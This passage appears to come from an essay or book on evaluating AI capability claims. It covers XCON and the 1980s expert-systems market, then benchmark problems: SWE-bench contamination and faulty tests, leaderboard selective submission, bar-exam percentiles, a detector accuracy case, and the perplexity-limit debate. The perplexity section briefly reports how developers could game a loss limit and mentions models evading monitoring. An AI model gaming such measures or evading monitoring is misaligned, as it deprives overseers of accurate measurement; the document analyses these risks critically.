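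The last two rows are harder to reconcile. XCON is unlikely to have gained 2,700 rules in under a year, so the 1986 article probably used an older count or a narrower definition. According to Bobrow and colleagues, about half of the roughly 2,500 rules added to the prototype refined the program's existing knowledge, about 35% dealt with new types of computer, and 15% covered new tasks such as planning the floor layout. So DEC needed about 1,250 more rules, which is more than the whole prototype contained, to improve a program that had already passed a test of expertise.

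The labour grew even faster. McDermott estimated that the work up to the end of the test took less than one person-year, and by 1986 the total was over 50 person-years. So about 98% of the work came after DEC had judged the program fit to replace human experts. A manager who knew only the first figure would have badly underestimated the budget.

The work did not taper off either, because DEC kept changing its products. Soloway and colleagues reported that about half the rules changed every year. With 6,200 rules, that is about 3,100 changes a year, or 12 every working day. They said the program performed satisfactorily but was becoming harder and harder to change.

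McDermott had found in 1981 that adding new rules required virtually no change to the old ones. A former DEC employee who helped to bring the program into the company remembers it differently, in a reader's comment on *AI memories*, a post by a former industry analyst on the blog Software Memories. In his account, new rules regularly sent XCON into an endless loop, and the programmers spent hours finding the cause. Eventually they added a counter that forced the rules to run in a fixed order, although the point of a rule-based program was that nobody had to specify the order. This is one man's memory, decades later, but it fits the difficulties that Soloway and colleagues described.

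XCON was probably worth all this effort. Bobrow and colleagues wrote that by 1986 it "configures over 97 percent" of the orders for VAX-11 systems. That could mean that 97% of orders went through the program or that it got 97% of them right. A Middlesex University lecture page, *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, supports the second reading. It gives an accuracy of 95 to 98% over 80,000 orders by 1986 but cites no source.

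Estimates of how much money it saved also vary. The lecture page gives $25 million a year. Communications of the ACM reports DEC's boast that XCON and a related system together saved more than $40 million a year. The second figure covers two systems and may refer to a later year, so both could be right. Neither figure comes with a calculation, and the size of the saving depends heavily on what DEC would have done without XCON. It might have hired more technical editors or sold fewer kinds of machine.

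Against this, Edward Feigenbaum later put the 1987 cost of maintaining DEC's configuration system at $2.7 million. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its internal expert systems. Communications of the ACM takes that figure from *Expert systems for configuration at Digital* (1989), an article by DEC's team. The 59 also maintained systems other than XCON, but even if all of them had worked only on XCON, at $125,000 each, they would have cost about $7.4 million a year, less than a third of the lower savings figure. XCON would therefore have been worth maintaining even if DEC's estimate of the savings was three times too high.

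### What another buyer could learn from XCON

By the late 1980s XCON was a success in all four senses, but its success was weak evidence for a company deciding whether to buy a shell.

A university research group wrote XCON for DEC in a programming language that the group had developed itself, and later revised the language while working on the project. DEC then hired a dozen people to take over the program, and those who worked on the rules needed about three months to learn the language. XCON showed what a strong research group and a committed manufacturer could do together over several years, which was not evidence of what a bank's computing department could do with a purchased shell and a training course.

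The task was also unusually suitable for an expert system. DEC designed the components, so it could find out for certain how they fitted together. The order form contained nearly all the information the program needed. When XCON made a mistake, a supervisor or technician usually found it within days, and the correction became a new rule. A program that approves loans might not get such feedback for years, and a program like MYCIN might never get it.

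Scale mattered just as much. If XCON processed 80,000 orders in seven years and saved $25 million a year, it saved about $2,200 an order. At that rate DEC needed only about 1,200 orders a year to cover the $2.7 million upkeep, and it had roughly ten times as many. A manufacturer with 300 orders a year could have built an equally good program and lost money on it every year. This calculation is rough, since a smaller firm would probably have fewer products and a smaller knowledge base to maintain. But much of the upkeep cost depends on how often the products change rather than how many the company sells.

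XCON was famous because it had worked, so a buyer also needed to know how many other companies had tried something similar and what had happened to them.

### Counting the systems in use

The best evidence on Britain is a survey for the government's Alvey project. In *Expert systems in UK business*, D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins updated a 1984 report by interviewing people at fifteen organisations, including British Telecom, Shell and ICI. They picked the companies most likely to have interesting experience rather than typical ones, and left out the banks, which they thought were not yet ready to talk.

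The most experienced teams in this sample had only 8 to 12 expert systems in operation, and such teams were rare. A slightly larger group had between two and five. Some "famous names in the field" had not yet put any system into business use. Because the sample favoured the leaders, the average British company must have had fewer. D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins nevertheless expected the number in use across Britain to rise sharply within a year.

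Most of the working systems were small. A typical one took between three months and two years of one person's time to build and ran on a personal computer. British Telecom's system for repairing office telephones had 270 rules. An engineer who had never built an expert system wrote it in 14 weeks, using less than ten days of the expert's time. Three repair centres used it, and at one it allowed a non-expert engineer to mend circuit boards without asking for help. British Gas's program for predicting corrosion in gas wells cut half a day's work to a few minutes, but the corrosion expert ran it himself because he knew when not to trust it.

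These are the developers' own descriptions, but they are believable because they are so modest. D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins described the benefits as "an unexpected usefulness in very narrow domains with no innate cleverness". They were less sure how companies checked that a system was fit for use, and presumed it was often a matter of opinion. An accurate and useful system could still be gone two years later, because projects tended to wither when the manager who had sponsored them moved to another job. This was the main reason some of the large projects failed.

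*Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (Cutter Information Corp., 1990) estimated that several hundred medium-sized to large expert systems were working in the United States, along with several thousand smaller ones for jobs like running help desks. It was the annual review in a trade newsletter edited by Paul Harmon, who called the method "less than scientific". The newsletter asked vendors and customers for figures and then "massaged" them until they were more or less consistent. Better information later usually showed that its estimates had been a little high.

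The same review gives figures for a rough comparison of tools sold with working systems. VP-Expert, the most popular cheap shell, had sold about 60,000 copies. If "several thousand" working systems means 5,000, then at most one copy in twelve led to a working system, even if every small system in the country had been built with VP-Expert. Many copies went to schools, where nobody intended to build a business system. Even so, a vendor who measured success by shell sales would have exaggerated it at least tenfold.

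In *If It Works, It's Not AI*, an MIT thesis based partly on interviews with people from the industry, Phillips (1999) concluded that very few of the expert systems built in the 1980s were ever deployed. Phillips was writing mainly about start-ups that sold expensive software to large companies, while most of the systems Harmon counted were small, so the two accounts don't necessarily conflict. Neither says how many projects companies had started. Without that number, we can't tell whether several thousand working systems means that most projects succeeded or that nearly all of them failed.

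Individual success stories have a similar weakness. At a 2018 reunion of people from the industry (Computer History Museum, *AI: Expert Systems Pioneer Meeting*), Denny Brown of Teknowledge described a program that helped GMAC, General Motors' finance company, look for fraud and mismanagement at car dealers. He liked to say that it had returned twice its cost eight months before GMAC started using it. One dealer's bankruptcy had cost GMAC $8 million, so the team ran the unfinished program on that dealer's old accounts, and it detected the trouble about a year ahead. The "return" was a loss GMAC might have avoided. As with PROSPECTOR at Mount Tolman, a test on one case with a known outcome also cannot show how many sound dealers the program would have flagged.

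Brian McCune, who built systems for the military, told the same meeting that a program costing $1 million had saved his client $500 million, but he couldn't say much about what it did. Software Memories recalls a man from United Airlines announcing in 1984 that a fare-setting system was earning over $100 million a year. The blog's author assumed he had misspoken, but others in the room believed him. Some of these stories may well be true. Companies had good reason to keep their best systems secret, as D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins also found, but the secrecy left buyers unable to tell a real success from a rumour.

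### How the claims lost credit

The market's decline began with the most expensive products. Many expert systems were written in Lisp, a programming language that AI researchers liked because they could build and change prototypes quickly in it. Lisp ran slowly on ordinary computers, so two companies that came out of MIT, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., sold workstations with special processors for it. Harmon's newsletter reported that in 1987 and 1988 the sellers of Lisp software realised that very few companies would want it. Several vendors of expert-system tools went out of business in those two years. By 1990 Symbolics was turning from hardware to software.

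Government funding became less certain at the same time. DARPA had won Congress's support for its Strategic Computing Initiative by promising direct military uses. Its work on speech recognition went well, but other parts disappointed, and budget cuts added to the problems. A history of the programme quoted in Communications of the ACM says DARPA's leaders chose "to sweep Strategic Computing under the carpet". After giving up the self-driving vehicle, they moved the computing money to high-performance numerical work, such as large scientific simulations.

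The programme had some benefits. Its support for Carnegie Mellon's experimental vehicles helped later work on self-driving cars. McCune remembers a 1989 discussion about whether to end the AI funding altogether, in which somebody said that one logistics program had saved enough to pay for 25 years of military AI research. The funding continued. But one logistics program, however valuable, does not support the assumption behind DARPA's initiative, that the methods were generally ready for large-scale use.

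Losing DARPA's money hurt the vendors directly. Phillips found that DARPA's research spending had made up a large part of the AI market, and that the firms with the best academic connections had depended on it most. Much of the worst case McDermott and colleagues had discussed in 1984 was now happening.

Yet the market as a whole was still growing in 1989, at least by the newsletter's estimates of what American vendors earned from selling tools:

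| Type of tool | 1988 ($ million) | 1989 ($ million) | 1990, forecast ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-sized, for workstations | 22.5 | 23.5 | 30 |
| Written in Lisp | 20 | 22.5 | 20 |
| For mainframes | 11 | 22 | 40 |
| Small, for personal computers | 11 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| For one kind of problem | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| Total | 67.5 | 80.5 | 108.5 |

The figures are uncertain. The same issue elsewhere gives $30 million for mid-sized tools in 1989, and a rival report by the research firm Ovum estimated the market at about twice that size. But the pattern is plausible. Companies were giving up on special machines and buying tools that ran on the mainframes they already owned.

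Harmon concluded that "the AI winter is over" and that 1991 and 1992 would be even better than 1990. He had reason to be more careful. A year earlier, his newsletter had forecast that vendors would sell 7,000 mid-sized tools and 400 mainframe tools in 1989. They sold about 4,500 and 237. The newsletter had also predicted that Lisp machine vendors and general-purpose Lisp tools would "all but disappear". It counted this prediction as correct, although its own figures showed that sales of Lisp tools had risen.

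The prosperous years did not come. Harmon had named Aion and AI Corp as the best-placed companies. They merged, and a larger software firm later absorbed them. Teknowledge and Carnegie Group became software consultancies, and Inference moved into customer service programs. In a 1993 talk at the field's main conference, Feigenbaum compared expert systems to a tiger in a cage. He later said the cage "wasn't going anywhere". At the 2018 reunion, Harmon said that the idea of every company running several expert systems had not worked out, and that the business model had been wrong from the start.

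### Why the market failed

The people who built the industry still disagree about what went wrong, but several blame management. Feigenbaum said AI was too obscure in the early 1980s to attract first-rate executives, and IntelliCorp, one of the companies he co-founded, went through five chief executives. Fox (1990), in *AI and expert system myths, legends, and facts*, attributed most failed projects to poor management or misconceptions about the technology. Phillips adds that the founders came from universities, where a clever prototype is an achievement in itself, and were slow to learn that customers wanted their problems solved.

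No doubt some of the companies were badly run. But this explanation is convenient for the inventors, because it clears the technology of blame, and it doesn't explain why every company ran into the same trouble. Relational databases, which store information in linked tables, came out of laboratories at about the same time, and professors and venture capitalists were involved in database companies too. Thomas Haigh, a historian at the reunion, remarked that somebody was going to become a billionaire from databases even if it wasn't Larry Ellison of Oracle. If demand for expert systems had been comparable, one of the dozens of firms should have found it.

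Cheap computers are a better explanation, but only for part of the collapse. A company had little reason to buy a special Lisp machine once an ordinary workstation could do the job. Lisp programs were also hard to connect to the databases where companies kept their records, and programmers who knew the language were scarce and expensive. This explains why the Lisp machine makers failed and why vendors got into trouble in the order they did. But Harmon pointed out in 2018 that firms selling tools for personal computers and mainframes faded at about the same time, and cheap hardware should have helped them.

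Several founders later thought they had mistaken their first customers for a market. Brad Allen of Inference recalled that his company was earning a million dollars a month almost as soon as it shipped its product. He called this "an illusion" because the buyers were early adopters, and the government was paying many of them to try things out. They learned what they wanted to know, then stopped buying or built their own. At Shell, Feigenbaum found the research department keen, but the manager who ran the company's main computers thought he was crazy to suggest putting Lisp on them. The sales figures of the mid-1980s were therefore good evidence that companies were curious about expert systems, but not that they would depend on them.

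This explains why vendors noticed the problem so late, but not why so many curious buyers decided against going further, since early database buyers were curious too. When Feigenbaum asked the head of Fujitsu's laboratories in 1987 what to tell Americans about Japan's experience, the answer was, "Tell them it's too hard to get the knowledge."

D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins seem to contradict this. They found that experts liked talking about their work and were generally good at explaining it, and they were rather scornful of academics who kept saying the process was difficult. But they also explained that it looked easy because companies dropped projects when the knowledge was hard to obtain and chose simpler ones. Their evidence therefore supports the Japanese view about the more ambitious systems, which were the ones the industry had promised. A buyer could get a telephone repair guide quickly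 and cheaply, but not a system equivalent to the company's best loan officer.

Getting knowledge from experts was difficult even in a favourable case like XCON. DEC's experts were cooperative and had the manuals in front of them, but they still could not say in advance everything the program needed to know. McDermott found that they supplied the missing knowledge only when they saw XCON make a mistake. At one point they wrongly swore that they had told him everything about two parts of the task, and he wrote those parts as ordinary code.

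The same problem continued for as long as a system was in use, because the system had to be maintained. Harmon said that a knowledge base handed to a new owner would be out of date within a year or two, because human experts keep learning. D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins thought that an expert system was much less trouble to maintain than a large conventional program, but most of the systems they saw were small and fairly new, unlike XCON. DEC could afford to maintain XCON only because it could spread the cost over so many orders. Communications of the ACM argues that few other companies could sustain such an investment, especially when AI specialists were scarce and expensive to hire.

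The cost of getting and keeping knowledge is probably the most important of these explanations, because it also accounts for the difference from databases. Oracle could write its product once and sell it to thousands of companies that already had records to put in it. The maker of a shell could also write its product once, but somebody then had to extract the knowledge for each new customer before the shell was of any use. Feigenbaum came close to saying this at the reunion. His slogan had always been that the power of these programs lay in their knowledge, and he admitted that the companies had been "selling reasoning, not answers".

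Some participants deny that the technology failed, because ordinary software absorbed it. Feigenbaum recalled that some people from Oracle at a mid-1980s tutorial said, "Oh, is that all you guys have?" They thought they could put the rules inside their own product. Several of the old shell vendors later sold their inference engines as tools for "business rules", and Harmon had heard that Wells Fargo once had 300 people working on such rules. Many products, including tax software and fraud alerts, now use versions of the technique.

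That is a real achievement, and it disproves the harshest things Gary Martins wrote about the field. But Harmon noted that the people who wrote business rules hardly ever interviewed an expert. They copied procedures from company manuals. The technology that spread was the inference engine, along with rules that were easy to obtain, whereas vendors had charged high prices for the promise that a company could put its best people's judgement into a machine.

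## Benchmark scores as claims about ability today

Most vendors of expert systems had no test results to show a customer. Developers of language models nearly always do, because they publish benchmark scores with each new model. A score is better evidence than a slide or an anecdote, but it describes performance on one set of questions, and buyers want to know about their own work. Suppose a developer announces that its model solved 81% of the problems on a programming benchmark, and a manager concludes that the model could fix most of the bugs in the company's software. The manager has assumed four things:

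1. **Items:** the problems are sound, and the model had not seen the answers.
2. **Score:** 81% is how well this model does on such problems, and not the luckiest of many attempts.
3. **Ability:** a model that solves these problems is good at fixing bugs in general.
4. **Use:** it will also fix bugs in this company's code, with the information its staff would provide.

If the developer adds that the model beats human programmers, the manager also needs to know which programmers. Each of these assumptions has been wrong in at least one well-documented case.

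### Faulty and familiar questions

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can repair real software. Each problem comes from a bug report or feature request in one of 12 public Python projects. The model gets the report and the code as it stood before the human fix, and has to write a change. The change must then pass all of the hidden tests, which check that it solves the problem and breaks nothing else.

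Many of the original SWE-bench problems were unfair, so OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems. It kept 500 and released them as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, and AI developers soon routinely reported their scores on it when announcing models. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting these scores and urged other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that many of the remaining problems were still faulty and that models had seen some of the answers.

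OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of the problems (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required a particular way of writing the fix. One set of tests called a function named get_annotation, a name that was not in the problem description, so correct solutions that used any other name failed. In another 26, the tests checked for something that was not in the description. For example, one description covered a single bug, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three.

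The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score 83.6%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so little room was left for honest improvement. The true share of faulty problems may be higher, because the engineers looked only at problems that o3 tended to fail. Problems with tests lenient enough to accept a wrong answer would more likely be among those that o3 passed.

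Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, was hard to avoid because the projects are public and many developers train their models on public code. OpenAI first noticed it when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter named edit_only that the description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the correct suggestion that this parameter might have been added around version 4.1 of the software. The 31 problems are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the best score had gained in six months, so contamination was large enough to matter. It does not necessarily explain that gain, since earlier models may have solved some of the same problems.

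OpenAI then checked three models from different companies in a systematic way:

- It gave another model, GPT-5, the full details of a problem, including the human fix, and up to 15 turns to get the model under test to reveal what it remembered.
- A judge model rated how much new information about the problem each reply contained.
- A second judge checked the strongest cases to make sure that GPT-5 had not given the answer away.

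All three models could reproduce details of some problems. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a problem's identification number, produced the exact correction, including the line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. This method can prove that a model has memorized a particular problem, but it does not measure how much of the model's score comes from memorization.

Faulty tests lower a model's score, while remembered answers raise it. The two problems also interact, because a model that has seen the original fix has a big advantage on a test with an unstated requirement. The highest scores could therefore go to the models with the most exposure to the answers, which is OpenAI's main reason for abandoning the benchmark. A knowledge engineer who tested a program on the cases used to correct it had a similar problem, but knew which cases those were.

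OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a temporary replacement. The same check also found some contamination in it, but the contamination was rarer and milder, and no model could reproduce a complete fix. OpenAI calls SWE-bench Pro "not perfect" and wants more benchmarks with privately written tasks and human graders, which cost much more to produce.

### The best of many attempts

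Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks models by popular vote. A visitor asks a question, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer. The site converts the votes into scores using the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that model A beats model B depends only on the gap between their scores:

chance that A wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

A gap of 100 points, for example, means that A wins about 64% of the time.

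This method gives a fair ranking only if developers do not choose which scores to reveal. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) showed that some did. The site let a small group of companies test several versions of a model privately and submit only their preferred version's score. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released its Llama 4 models.

Suppose that all 27 versions were equally good. Their measured scores would still differ by luck, because each comes from a limited number of votes. The standard error is the typical size of that error. One version's score will be at least two standard errors too high only about 2.3% of the time, but the chance that this happens to at least one of 27 is

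1 − 0.9772^27 ≈ 0.46

On average, the highest of the 27 scores is about two standard errors above that version's true score. Against evenly matched opponents, the standard error on this scale is roughly 347 points divided by the square root of the number of votes. With 1,000 votes per version, it is 11 points, so the best of 27 would look about 22 points better than it was, an advantage that a company submitting a single model would not get.

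The paper's own simulation produced a much larger effect, an increase of about 100 points from only ten versions. Luck alone would rarely do that, because the best of ten equally good versions scores on average about 1.5 standard errors too high. A 100-point gain would therefore require a standard error of 65 points, which means fewer than 30 votes for each version. The simulated versions probably differed in quality, in which case the company would have deserved part of its gain for finding a version that voters preferred. But the ranking would still compare one company's best of ten with another company's only entry. The researchers also submitted several versions to the real site and reported that a developer could gain an advantage even from identical or nearly identical models.

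The site's operators replied that any developer was welcome to submit more models, and that it made no sense to publish scores for models the public could not use. Neither reply removes the bias. A simple fix is to choose the best version with one set of votes and score it with a new set, because good luck in the first set does not carry over. The effect of luck should fade anyway as the site collects more votes after a release, but by then the company has already announced its rank.

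### Whether the questions measure the ability

A benchmark can have sound questions and accurate scores and still lack construct validity, because it doesn't measure the ability it is meant to measure. Andrew Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles about benchmarks from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing for *Measuring what Matters* (2025). About half of the benchmarks were meant to measure an abstract quality, such as reasoning or harmlessness, without clearly defining it. A researcher might use "reasoning" to mean solving school arithmetic problems, while a law firm might take it to mean legal argument. Only 16% of the articles used statistical tests to compare models, so in the rest a reader could not easily tell whether a difference in scores was real or due to chance.

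One way to find out what a benchmark measures is to compare how it ranks models with how other benchmarks rank them. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts this approach, which psychologists have long used for tests of people, to 56 benchmarks. Tests of the same ability should rank models in much the same order (convergent validity), and tests of different abilities should produce less similar rankings (discriminant validity). If a legal-reasoning benchmark's rankings closely match those of a general-knowledge quiz but only loosely match those of another legal-reasoning benchmark, it probably measures knowledge more than reasoning.

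This approach is harder to use on AI models than on people. Newer and larger models tend to be better at almost everything, so scores on nearly any two benchmarks will rise together if the sample includes both old and new models. Agreement between two benchmarks is then only weak evidence that they measure the same ability. Clear disagreement between two benchmarks that are supposed to measure the same ability is more informative.

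Another way is to change the questions. In 2024 researchers at the data company Scale AI wrote about 1,200 new arithmetic word problems to match GSM8K, a popular benchmark of school mathematics. A model that had learned to solve such problems should have done equally well on the new ones. Accuracy fell by up to 8% for some families of models, which suggests that they had partly memorised the original questions or adapted to them too closely. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop.

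That same year, *GSM-Symbolic*, a study by researchers at Apple, turned GSM8K problems into templates with changeable names and numbers. Accuracy tended to fall when only the numbers changed. The researchers then added remarks that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer. In one problem, a man picks kiwis on three days, and five of them are slightly smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five. Across the models tested, irrelevant remarks reduced accuracy by up to 65%.

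Changing the numbers leaves the method of solution the same, so a large drop in score suggests memorisation or careless calculation. Adding an irrelevant remark makes the problem harder, because the reader has to decide whether it matters, and some schoolchildren would also subtract the kiwis. To judge whether a model's drop is unusually large, testers should give the altered questions to people as well. The models in both studies are long out of date, so their results should not count against current models. But testers can still use the method on almost any benchmark, and make new versions of the questions whenever developers have had time to train on the old ones.

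### GPT-4 and the bar exam

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated version of the bar exam, which most American lawyers must pass before they can practise. OpenAI put the model's score, 298 out of 400, around the top 10% of test takers. In 2024 Eric Martínez's *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* found that the percentile depended heavily on the comparison group.

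| Comparison group | GPT-4's percentile, whole exam | GPT-4's percentile, essays |
|---|---|---|
| People who took the exam in February | About 90th | Not given |
| People who took it in July | Below 69th | About 48th |
| People taking it for the first time | About 62nd | About 42nd |
| People who passed | About 48th | About 15th |

The "top 10%" figure apparently came from February results in Illinois. Many February candidates have already failed the exam in July, so they score lower on average than other candidates. OpenAI's wording, however, suggested a comparison with test takers in general. The last row compares GPT-4 with qualified lawyers, among whom it was about average overall and weak on the essays.

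Martínez reproduced the score on the multiple-choice part but questioned how the graders had marked the essays, so the essay percentiles are less certain. The simpler claim that GPT-4 could pass was much better supported, because 298 was well above the pass mark in every state that used this exam. The percentile was an overclaim because of the test-takers GPT-4 was compared with. In their evaluation of MYCIN, Yu and colleagues had avoided this problem by publishing each prescriber's score separately, so readers could choose the comparison themselves.

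### A detector tested on other people's writing

Even a high score against a suitable comparator may not hold for the customer's material. The American company Workado sold AI Content Detector, a program for checking whether a person or an AI had written a text. According to the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal, Workado claimed that the program was over 98% accurate across all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude. This claim specifies the system, the task, the conditions and the level of accuracy, so an outsider could check it.

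The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against misleading advertising, brought a case against Workado in April 2025 over its AI content detector. Workado had said that it developed the detector with a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The complaint alleged that it had used only academic abstracts and text from ChatGPT (Inside Global Tech, *AI Content Detection Company Settles FTC Allegations of Misrepresentations*, 2025). Independent testers found that the detector was right about general-purpose text only 53% of the time (Data Privacy and Security Insider, *Workado Settles with FTC over Alleged Misrepresentations of AI Accuracy*, 2025), which the FTC said was no better than a coin toss.

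The difference matters to anyone who acts on the result. Suppose a teacher checks a class in which one essay in ten is AI-written, using a detector that is equally accurate on human and AI writing. Before the check, the odds that an essay is AI-written are 1 to 9. A warning from a detector that is 98% accurate multiplies those odds by 98 ÷ 2 = 49, which raises the probability from 10% to about 84%. A warning from one that is 53% accurate multiplies them by only 53 ÷ 47 ≈ 1.13, which raises the probability to about 11%. The teacher would learn almost nothing from the second warning and could easily accuse an innocent student by acting on it.

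This looks like a modern case of brittleness. The detector may have worked well on academic abstracts, but it did little better than chance on ordinary writing. A customer who believed the advertisement had no reason to suspect that ordinary writing was outside its domain. Workado settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. The final order, which FKKS's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues* dates to 28 August 2025, bars the company from advertising the accuracy of its detectors unless it has what the FTC calls "competent and reliable evidence" for the claim, but does not require it to improve the detector.

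### What benchmarks do well

Benchmarks are more reliable for comparing models than for predicting how well a model will do a particular job. If every model takes the same test under the same conditions, a faulty question usually lowers all their scores and leaves their ranking mostly intact. SWE-bench Verified was useful in this way for some time. OpenAI still thinks it was a strong signal of progress after its release, before contamination and faulty tests began to account for most of the remaining differences in scores.

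A single benchmark stops being informative when the best models answer nearly everything correctly. The research group Epoch AI deals with this by combining many benchmarks in its *Capabilities Index*, which uses the pattern of scores to estimate an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, placing the models on a common scale. Researchers can then compare two models that took different tests, and replace an easy old benchmark with a hard new one without breaking the series. Epoch AI also publishes a margin of error. It put Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, at 154, with an interval from about 152 to 158.

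The index shows changes in the speed of progress that would be hard to see in any one benchmark. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that from April 2024 the best score rose about 90% faster than before. METR, an independent evaluator, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete about half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. Progress on that measure also sped up, by 40% from October 2024. The two measures give different sizes and dates for the change, but both show faster progress, and neither result depends on whether a model can replace a worker.

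Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. Some developers have therefore turned to a measure that does not need increasingly difficult questions.

### The dispute over perplexity

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives a probability to each possible next token. The score depends on the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

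log-perplexity = −(sum of the logarithms of those probabilities) ÷ number of tokens

A lower log-perplexity is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of 0.69, using natural logarithms. Its perplexity would be 2, the same as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. Researchers also call log-perplexity "loss", and they usually measure it after pretraining, the stage in which the model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, a later stage, the model practises tasks such as writing code and receives rewards for good results.

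On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the company's record on log-perplexity and proposed using the measure across the industry. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argued that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from learning to predict data, so progress in prediction is the key to understanding progress in AI. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. OpenAI had tested 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and about seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year, from February 2026.

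Pachocki wanted developers to agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and not to cross each one until they had better ways to understand and monitor AI behaviour. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, expanded on this in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and proposed that developers prove their safeguards are adequate before passing each one. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they called perplexity the company's "closest approximation of model IQ". They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

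"Model IQ" is a claim about construct validity. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic disputed it four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but argued that it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

A limit on loss misses whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's reply to a proposed AI speed limit, gives Kaplan's figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's combined measure of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) also compares GPT-4o with o3, which had roughly the same loss but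 scored 22 points apart, and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

These figures are strong evidence against using loss alone to rank finished models, provided the combined score is a better measure of ability. Reinforcement learning could in principle improve a model more on benchmark-like problems than on other work, but anyone defending loss as the better measure would have to argue that this explains most of a 22-point gap.

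Kaplan also objected that developers could easily game the measure. Companies normally want good benchmark scores, but under a limit they would want bad ones. A developer could change the training so that loss got worse while the model stayed just as capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A very capable model could work well without ever using the letter Z. If it gave Z a probability of zero, its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite, so it would satisfy any limit. An auditor would notice that trick, but might miss a subtler one or be unable to say whether an unusual training method counted as gaming.

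Even honest companies could get different scores for the same ability, because they divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, 2026) points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its perplexity per token. Suppose two models each give a word a probability of one quarter. One treats the word as a single token, so its log-perplexity is 1.39. The other splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of one half, so its log-perplexity per token is 0.69, although both models predicted the word equally well. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this, and Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could fairly easily create a shared set of texts for the test.

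Kaplan's remaining objection was that if only pretraining had a limit, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to make a model behave in ways people don't intend. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for this stage and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Pachocki had already acknowledged part of this. Larsen and colleagues note that the original proposal listed several difficulties, including advances outside pretraining, comparison between companies, the lack of a clear link to practical tests, and uncertainty about how low perplexity can go. It also mentioned "other measurements". Kaplan's points are therefore strong objections to using perplexity as a substitute for measuring ability, but weaker objections to using it as one of several limits. Larsen and colleagues support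 the latter use because a concrete number is harder to game than a general promise to show that a model is safe. But they also think that further training may already be enough to turn existing pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher, in which case a limit on perplexity could come too late.

Kaplan suggested that developers also track how capable the finished model is, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Perplexity on a sample of code measures none of these directly.

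## From test scores to useful work today

Even a benchmark with sound questions and honestly reported scores measures only how a model performs alone on a prepared task. A company that buys the model wants to know whether its staff will work better with it, and eventually whether the company will produce more. "AI can do a day's programming" could mean that a model passed the tests on a prepared problem, that a programmer using it finished a day's work by lunchtime, or that a firm released more software. Researchers now have some evidence on all three, and a good result for the model alone often shrinks or disappears when they study the people or organisations using it.

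### Models alone on real work

OpenAI's GDPval is closer to real work than most benchmarks because hundreds of experts helped build its tasks, which cover a wide range of American jobs. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) reported in February that GPT-5.2 already matched industry experts on it, while AI's effects on the economy remained "muted". That same month, Brand and Burnham reviewed GDPval and two similar benchmarks in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026). They expected AI to become more useful as it improved on such tests, but thought the tasks were too self-contained to show that it could take over a whole job. At work, somebody usually has to find the right files and decide what the task is before starting.

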